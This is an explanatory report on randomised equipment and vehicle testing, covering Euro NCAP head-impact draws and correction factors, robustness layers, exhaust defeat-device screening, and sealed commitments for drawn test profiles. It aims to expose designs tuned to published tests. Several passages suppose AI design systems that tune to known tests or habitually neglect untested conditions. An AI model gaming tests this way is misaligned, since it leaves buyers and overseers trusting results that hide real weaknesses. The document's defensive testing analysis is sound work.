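| Stirrer positions | Strongest exposure, on average | Range that contains 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.9 dB | 1.8 to 7.4 dB |
| 50 | 6.5 dB | 4.5 to 8.4 dB |
| 200 | 7.7 dB | 6.2 to 9.2 dB |

In a radio test, a laboratory could choose new stirrer positions for every product, so that no designer could know which field pattern the box would meet. With 12 positions, the strongest exposure could easily differ by several decibels from one box to another, but with 200, most boxes would be within 3 dB of each other. Using more positions to make results comparable takes time but hardly wears the box, because a radio field at these levels usually disturbs a circuit without damaging it. Adding test time is a much bigger problem for vibration,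 because each extra minute wears the only qualification model.

The chamber also removes the need to guess which side of the box is most vulnerable. But at low frequencies, too few wave patterns fit into the room for the statistics to hold. A room of 5 by 4 by 3 metres has its lowest resonance at about 48 MHz, and engineers would normally use it only above roughly three times that frequency. The reflections also blur short pulses, such as radar pulses. Because the waves arrive from all directions, a box that is especially sensitive from one direction may receive less power than it would from a single beam of the same strength aimed at that side. Engineers can raise the level to allow for this if they know roughly how directional the box is.

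Stirring changes the field pattern but not the list of frequencies, so it would not have exposed the radio altimeters' weakness to 5G.

### How examination boards do it

Examination boards face a similar problem every year, because they cannot reuse a paper that candidates have seen, and a new one is never exactly as hard as the last. If this year's average is lower, the paper may have been harder or the candidates weaker. To tell which, some boards include a set of questions in both papers.

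Suppose candidates for paper A average 60 marks and score 14 out of 20 on the shared questions. Candidates for paper B average 56 marks and score 12 on the same questions. In both groups, the marks have a standard deviation of 10 on the whole paper and 3 on the shared questions. A mark of 60 on paper A goes with 14 on the shared questions. In the second group, a candidate with 14 is two marks above average there, which corresponds on paper B to

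56 + (10/3) × (14 − 12) ≈ 62.7.

The board should treat 60 on paper A as equal to about 63 on paper B, because paper B was easier. Paper B's average was lower because weaker candidates took it.

A customer could copy this by giving every box the same core of published tests and adding a varied part, but would probably test too few boxes for a precise comparison. If 2,000 candidates sit each exam paper and marks have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 0.3 marks. With the same standard deviation and only five boxes per profile, it rises to 6.3 marks, more than twice the correction in the example. The laboratory would also need graded results, such as how far a resonance shifted, because pass or fail results from ten boxes give very little information.

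The method also assumes that the shared core measures the same ability as the varied part, and designers who prepare for the core would undermine this. A box tuned to the published core does well on it but may do badly on the varied part. The calculation would then raise the box's result as if the varied profile had been hard, which rewards the weakness the varied part was meant to find. Examination boards have the same problem when shared questions leak, so they keep the questions secret and replace them.

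Unlike an examination board, which cannot know how hard a question is until people have answered it, a laboratory can record the shaker's motion and calculate the fatigue damage spectrum without testing a product. It can also mount the same instrumented dummy on the shaker before each varied run and compare the strains. This calibrates the profile against a dummy that nobody has an interest in tuning, because no supplier designed it. The dummy would need parts that resemble those in real boxes, and it would still not reveal flaws that it does not share with them.

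A common core is still useful because it gives buyers results under identical conditions, which they can compare without an equivalence model. If boxes of one design respond differently to the core in two laboratories, engineers also have reason to check the equipment and fixtures before blaming the varied profile.

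## How much does choosing test conditions at random catch?

A laboratory that wants to vary a test can let an engineer pick the conditions or draw them at random. An engineer can aim at likely weak spots, but also has habits that a supplier may learn. A random draw has no habits, and its chance of finding a flaw is easy to calculate. If the flaw shows in a share p of the conditions that the laboratory may draw, n independent draws find it with probability

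P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

because the flaw escapes only if every draw misses it.

| Share p of conditions that show the flaw | 3 draws | 10 draws | 30 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% | 29 |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 45% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 2,995 |

If a randomly chosen test has a small chance p of exposing a weakness, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3/p tests. Random testing is therefore good at finding weaknesses that appear under many conditions, but poor at finding those that appear under few. If IIHS had tossed a coin to decide which side of each car would hit its barrier, a single crash would have had a 50% chance of exposing the weakness in each SUV with a weak passenger's side.

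### What a draw costs

A software tester can test 149 randomly drawn conditions overnight, but each test on physical equipment takes laboratory and staff time and uses up some of the product's life. In the earlier fatigue example, ten two-minute runs at the qualification level would do as much damage to one box as more than five hours of launch vibration, so a failure in the tenth run might show only that the testing had worn the box out. Spreading the runs over several units avoids this but requires building more units.

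Suppose each extra run costs $100,000, a flaw that reaches service costs $50 million, and one design in ten has such a flaw. The nth draw is worth making if

0.1 × $50 million × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ > $100,000.

With p = 10%, each of the first 16 draws is worth more than it costs, but with p = 2%, even the first draw only breaks even. The prices are invented, but at any price, a customer who mainly fears narrow flaws will soon do better with another method than with more draws.

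### What the draw can reach

The share p is the chance that a condition drawn at random from the laboratory's chosen range triggers the flaw, so it depends on the range as well as the flaw. If all the conditions that trigger the flaw lie outside the range, p is zero and no number of draws will find the flaw. For example, random draws inside the radio altimeters' own band would not have exposed their weakness to 5G signals outside it.

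Independent draws are also not the most efficient way to test within R. In the earlier example of six factors with five levels each, a flaw that needs two factors at particular levels has p = 1/25, or 4%, so 25 random draws find it 64% of the time. The orthogonal array with 25 runs always finds it, because the array contains every pair of levels. If the flaw needs three factors at particular levels, 25 random draws find it 18% of the time. The array contains 20% of the possible triples of levels, but a designer who has seen the array knows which ones it contains.

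If the laboratory shuffles the labels of the levels before each test programme, nobody can work out in advance which combinations the array will miss. The shuffled array still covers every pair, and each triple has a 20% chance of being in it. With the same 25 runs, it is more likely than independent draws to catch either kind of flaw.

### Pedestrian heads and car bonnets

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their star ratings, already uses random draws in a physical test of how badly a car would injure the head of a pedestrian or cyclist it hits. The current rules are in its *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impacts Protocol* (2026).

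The laboratory marks a grid of points over the bonnet, the windscreen and the parts around them. Before the marking begins, the manufacturer must submit a predicted head injury criterion (HIC) for every point. The HIC is calculated from how sharply and for how long a dummy head slows down. A HIC below 650 is green and scores 1. Above that, yellow (up to 1000) scores 0.75, orange (up to 1350) scores 0.5, brown (up to 1700) scores 0.25, and red scores 0.

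The programme's secretariat then draws ten grid points at random, in proportion to the predicted colours. The manufacturer may pay for up to ten more tests, but must state the number when it submits its predictions, and the secretariat draws all the locations together. The manufacturer therefore cannot wait for a bad result before buying more tests. The laboratory fires a dummy head at each chosen point at 40 km/h and must hit within 10 mm of it.

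The random draw excludes some points. The roof and the pillars beside the windscreen count as red unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The draw also excludes green points well inside the windscreen, although one test must always be at one of these points. The manufacturer may also declare a few places unpredictable, such as those around the wipers, and the laboratory tests these separately.

The results produce a correction factor:

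correction factor = measured score / predicted score.

In Euro NCAP's worked example, the manufacturer predicted 6.25 points for the ten chosen locations and the car earned 7.00, so the factor is 7.00/6.25 = 1.12. The prediction for the whole grid was 154.25 points, which becomes

154.25 × 1.12 = 172.76.

Another 15.5 points come from pillars and unpredictable places, for a total of 188.26 out of a possible 259. That is 72.7%, so the car gets 7.27 of the 10 points available for head protection. Ten impacts have therefore changed the score for more than 200 untested places.

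The factor can also lower a score. In an example from ANCAP (2023), the programme for Australia and New Zealand, a car earned 6.50 points where its manufacturer had predicted 7.00. The resulting factor of 0.929 reduces the predicted grid score from 144 points to 133.8.

If the factor falls outside an accepted range, the secretariat investigates and decides what to do. ANCAP (2017) accepted factors from 0.75 to 1.25, and its example used 15 test points. The 2023 edition narrowed the range to 0.85–1.15, which is also Euro NCAP's current range. ANCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact* (2026) now follows the European procedure closely.

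#### What a manufacturer gains by exaggerating

If the manufacturer in the European example had overstated 24 of the 237 ordinary grid points by one colour, its total would have been 6 points too high. Ten tests would have about a 66% chance of hitting at least one of the 24 if the secretariat could draw any of the 237. On average, one test in ten would score a quarter of a point below its prediction, and the correction factor would then take about 6 points off the total. The manufacturer would therefore gain nothing on average, even though nobody would learn which of the untested points it had overstated.

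Ten points give only a rough correction. In the example, three of the ten scored one colour better than predicted and seven matched the prediction. That scatter gives the factor a standard error of about 0.06, so another draw on the same car could easily have given a bonus of 6% instead of 12%. Twenty tests would reduce the standard error to about 0.04.

The published tolerance lets manufacturers slightly overstate their predictions. Because results vary between laboratories and simulations, the assessors allow a 10% difference in HIC before they change a predicted colour. A point that measures 700 belongs in the yellow band but counts as green if the manufacturer predicted green. A manufacturer with accurate simulations could therefore claim the better colour wherever it expects a result just over a boundary.

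Equipment buyers could copy the predictions and the random draw, but not the correction factor. An average makes sense for a car's rating because the rating adds up many places on the bonnet, but a satellite box can work under 98% of the required conditions and still fail its mission if the remaining 2% destroy it.

#### Bumpers that shrink the test area

A manufacturer can also influence which test conditions can be drawn. In the United States, the *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) from NHTSA, the road safety regulator, adopts most of the European pedestrian tests. Under the notice, NHTSA tests ten head-impact points per vehicle and uses the results to correct the manufacturer's whole set of results.

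NHTSA also looked at the leg tests, in which a laboratory fires a dummy leg at points along the bumper. Under the European method, laboratories found the ends of the test area by holding a plane against the bumper at 60 degrees to the car's centreline. Some manufacturers began moulding small "touch points" into the lower part of the bumper, which the plane touched first. On some vehicles, this shrank the test area to as little as 40% of the vehicle's width.

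If a weakness lies in the other 60%, p is zero. The regulator proposed a different gauge for finding the corners and a rule that the test area must include the full width of the stiff beam behind the bumper. For equipment, the customer should likewise define the range from the conditions in service, not from product features that the supplier can change.

### Small changes to a braking test

Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP told Auto Express that some manufacturers had tuned their automatic braking systems to do well under the known conditions of the programme's tests instead of in real situations, while others had consistently worked on real-world performance.

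*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes the remedy. Euro NCAP widened the range of speeds and impact positions in its tests and added "robustness layers", which are small, realistic changes to a standard scenario. For a car approaching another that is braking, the old protocol had four test cases, while the new one has eleven speed combinations and seven impact positions. For collisions ahead and lane departure, about 80% of the score still comes from a standard range of conditions, 10% from an extended range and 10% from the layers.

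Layers that affect a system's decisions work much like the head test. The manufacturer predicts the car's results, and Euro NCAP draws verification tests at random. For each scenario, it also draws one layer, such as a slightly different speed or starting position for the pedestrian, and applies it to all the verification tests. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails the layer, and Euro NCAP runs the remaining tests without that layer. A car can earn robustness points in a scenario only if it has at least half the points for the standard range, so robustness cannot make up for poor basic performance.

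In one of the layers, a human driver replaces the robot that normally steers or controls the speed. This makes the test more realistic and removes a clue that software could use to recognise it, because few people hold a speed and a path as steadily as a robot. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) requires the driver to hold the wheel in a neutral position and avoid harsh movements after the handover.

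Early trials on four cars support choosing test conditions at random, but they don't give a failure rate. Palao and colleagues report that some systems with high scores in the standard scenario reacted much worse after testers placed traffic cones by the road, parked a car nearby or partly hid the pedestrian. Changes to a target's speed, direction or starting position caused problems more often than changes to its surroundings. Some loss of performance is reasonable when a test gets harder, but the cases where a minor change had a disproportionate effect are worrying.

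#### A draw from a public menu

Manufacturers can look up the possible changes in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), which lists twelve for an adult who walks into the road from the near side. The pedestrian may walk at 8 km/h, for example, or start a quarter closer to the point of impact. A lamp post 23 cm thick, a traffic light pole of 12 cm or a sign pole of 7 cm may stand between 1 and 1.5 metres from the pedestrian's path.

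A manufacturer could prepare for all twelve items on the list, and its cars would then probably handle lamp posts and fast walkers better, but it might still neglect a pushchair or a fallen branch. The list is therefore a longer public test. If positions and speeds are drawn at random from a continuous range, a designer has little choice but to make the system work throughout that range.

Most of the twelve changes concern what the car's sensors see, and Euro NCAP mainly relies on the manufacturer's own evidence for these. It may ask for a track test but does not routinely run one. The random check therefore covers less than the published list suggests.

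Palao and colleagues expect fixed tests to become less adequate as carmakers use AI whose behaviour is not fully repeatable. For 2029 and later, they want manufacturers to declare the whole range of conditions in which a system works, so that assessors can sample from it. Euro NCAP plans to update its protocols every three years, which also limits how long a manufacturer can benefit from tuning a system to one edition.

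### Exhaust tests since Volkswagen

Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory test, and regulators responded by measuring exhaust gases on real roads. In the European Union, new types of car have had to pass an on-road test for nitrogen oxides since September 2017. The car carries portable instruments on a drive of 90 to 120 minutes, split roughly equally between town, country roads and motorways. The tester chooses the route, but the rules limit the temperature, the altitude and how hard the driver may accelerate.

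No two trips are identical, so regulators compare each result with a single limit that allows for the variation. This limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor, which started at 2.1, fell to 1.43 and is 1.1 under more recent rules. A pass shows that the car stayed below the limit, but a buyer cannot use it to rank two cars tested on different days.

An on-road test with published boundaries can still miss software that changes the engine's behaviour outside them, so regulators also run screening tests under unannounced conditions. In September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions that drivers could reasonably meet in normal use, to look for defeat devices. The European Commission's January 2017 guidance similarly recommends changing the standard test, such as by starting with a warm engine or testing at a different temperature.

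The American screening produced a result within sixteen months. In January 2017, the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of fitting about 104,000 diesel vehicles with at least eight undisclosed software functions that affected emissions. It said the expanded tests had revealed higher nitrogen oxide emissions in normal use. As with Volkswagen, the measurements alone could not establish intent. The company denied having set out to cheat and settled the civil case in 2019, but its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge in 2022.

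Britain's Department for Transport tested 37 diesel models in 2016 and found no software like Volkswagen's outside the Volkswagen group. But on the road, the newer models emitted on average about six times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The varied tests had mostly revealed ordinary tuning for the laboratory test, which was legal or at least hard to challenge at the time.

These programmes cannot show what share of defeat devices screening finds. They also have an advantage over equipment laboratories, because driving a car for another two hours does it hardly any harm.

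### A public core and a drawn supplement

A customer could apply the same idea to aircraft, military or space equipment by dividing qualification into two parts. Every product would go through the same public tests, which keeps results comparable and certificates useful. The laboratory would then run a few extra test profiles, drawn at random from a published range after the design freeze.

The supplier has to trust that the laboratory did not pick a harsh profile after seeing the design, and the buyer has to trust that it did not pick an easy one. A sealed commitment can reassure both. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. Anyone can calculate the string from the text, but finding a different text that gives the same string is practically impossible. The procedure could run as follows:

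1. Before design work starts, the customer publishes the core tests, the range R for the supplement and the rule that turns a random number into a test profile.
2. The laboratory generates a long secret number and publishes its hash.
3. The supplier freezes the design and deposits hashes of the drawings and the software, along with predictions of how the box will behave across R.
4. The laboratory waits for a public random number that appears after the freeze. NIST, for instance, runs a service that issues a new one every minute. It combines this number with its secret one and calculates the profile.
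5. After the tests, the laboratory reveals its secret number. Anyone can check it against the published hash and recalculate the profile.

The laboratory cannot influence the result because it committed itself before the public number existed, and the supplier cannot predict the profile without the secret number. The secret number must be long. There are only 15,625 possible profiles, so a computer could otherwise hash every one in less than a second and see which matched.

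To turn the combined number into a setting of the six factors, the laboratory can divide it by 15,625 and write the remainder in base 5. A remainder of 7,302 becomes

7,302 = 2×5⁵ + 1×5⁴ + 3×5³ + 2×5² + 0×5 + 2,

so the six factors take levels 2, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 2. If the chamber cannot produce that combination, the published rule moves on to the next one that it can.

The core should come first, so that every supplier's box starts the comparable tests in the same condition. The supplement then needs a second unit or an agreed allowance for wear. For vibration, engineers can estimate that allowance from the equivalence of fatigue damage.

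The supplier's predictions make each draw more informative than a pass alone. Suppose the supplier predicts that a circuit board will move 0.2 mm under the drawn conditions, and it moves 0.5 mm without breaking. The box has passed, but the supplier's model is wrong for conditions that nobody had tested, and the customer has reason to ask where else it is wrong. A supplier that uses an AI system for design should be able to provide such predictions with little extra work.

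#### How much the supplement would catch

Three supplementary runs have only a 27% chance of finding a flaw that shows in 10% of R, but they may still change how suppliers behave. If a failed qualification costs a supplier $4 million, neglecting that tenth of the range costs it about $1.1 million in expectation. A supplier that knows this will neglect it only if doing so saves more than that. For a flaw that shows in 2% of R, the expected cost falls to about $235,000, so the deterrent is weaker.

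The odds improve if the same weakness recurs in many products. A design team or an AI system that habitually neglects the same 2% of conditions might produce 100 different boxes. With three draws for each, the laboratory makes 300 draws in all, and the chance that at least one exposes the habit is

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

This works only if somebody compares results across products and suppliers, and traces a failure to the system that designed the part. Most of the flawed boxes would also have passed by then. But a single AI system could design equipment for many companies, so a shared record of its failures would be more useful than one for a single engineer.

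#### What exists and what does not

ECSS, DO-160 and MIL-STD-810 do not provide for a random supplement, so the evidence for the scheme comes from other fields:

| Element | In practice | Only proposed here |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of test points | Head-impact tests by Euro NCAP and ANCAP | Random profiles in equipment qualification |
| Predictions deposited before the draw | The same head-impact tests | Predictions for a range of combined stresses |
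| Varied conditions judged against one limit | On-road exhaust tests | Supplementary profiles judged against the contract |
| Unannounced conditions | Screening for defeat devices | Profiles that stay secret until the test is over |
| Sealed commitment | Cryptographic protocols | Proof that a laboratory did not alter a test profile |

A trial could begin with a cheap bracket instead of flight hardware. A customer could ask several teams to design one, tell half of them the exact tests and the other half only the core and the range, and then test all the brackets across the whole range. If the second group's brackets were no stronger than the first group's outside the core, the main argument for the supplement would fail.

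### Other uses for the same money

A buyer with money for a few more weeks of testing has other options, and some find flaws that random draws would probably miss.

The buyer could pay for combined-environment tests such as Method 520 of MIL-STD-810. If engineers know that a product will be hot while it vibrates, they should test that combination every time instead of relying on a random draw to include it. Random choice is more useful for combinations that nobody has a particular reason to suspect. The shuffled array combines the two approaches by planning a set of combined tests but keeping their details unpredictable. However, it needs a shaker joined to a chamber for all 25 runs.

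Testing to failure measures how much stress a design can take beyond the requirement, which a pass does not show. After qualification, the laboratory raises the stress step by step until the box breaks. Of two boxes that passed at 3 dB above the expected vibration, one may fail at 4 dB and the other at 10 dB. A design tuned to the requirement will tend to fail soon after the limit, as the AI-designed stent probably would, since it barely met some of its limits. Random draws inside R would not expose such a design, because it passes everywhere in R.

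Aircraft manufacturers have tested wings this way. A wing has to withstand 150% of the greatest load expected in service. In 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke at 154%. The wing of Airbus's A380 broke between 145% and 150% in 2006, and Airbus strengthened it. Engineers learned from both results how accurate their calculations were. If the tests had stopped at 150%, they would have learned this only for the A380.

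Testing space equipment to failure can be surprisingly cheap. The qualification model is normally not allowed to fly, so the supplier can often break it once the qualification programme is complete, unless it needs the unit to investigate later faults. But an overstressed box may fail in a way that would never happen in service, and the method also has the usual limits of a harsh test on a single unit.

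Monitoring in service covers conditions that no one thought to include in R. If a flaw appears only in conditions that occur in 0.01% of flight hours, ten test conditions drawn at random from ordinary flying have a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A fleet of 200 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, spends about 60 hours a year in those conditions. Operators have a good chance of noticing the flaw if they record failures together with temperature, vibration and operating mode.

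The drawback of monitoring is that users encounter the flaw first. It is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a box that has a backup and that mechanics can replace overnight, but a poor one for a part whose first failure could bring down an aircraft. Satellite operators can monitor their equipment closely but can seldom repair it, so what they learn mostly helps with the next satellite. They can also report faults to whoever sets the test range R, because a fault that appeared in orbit under conditions outside R is a good reason to extend R before the next draw.
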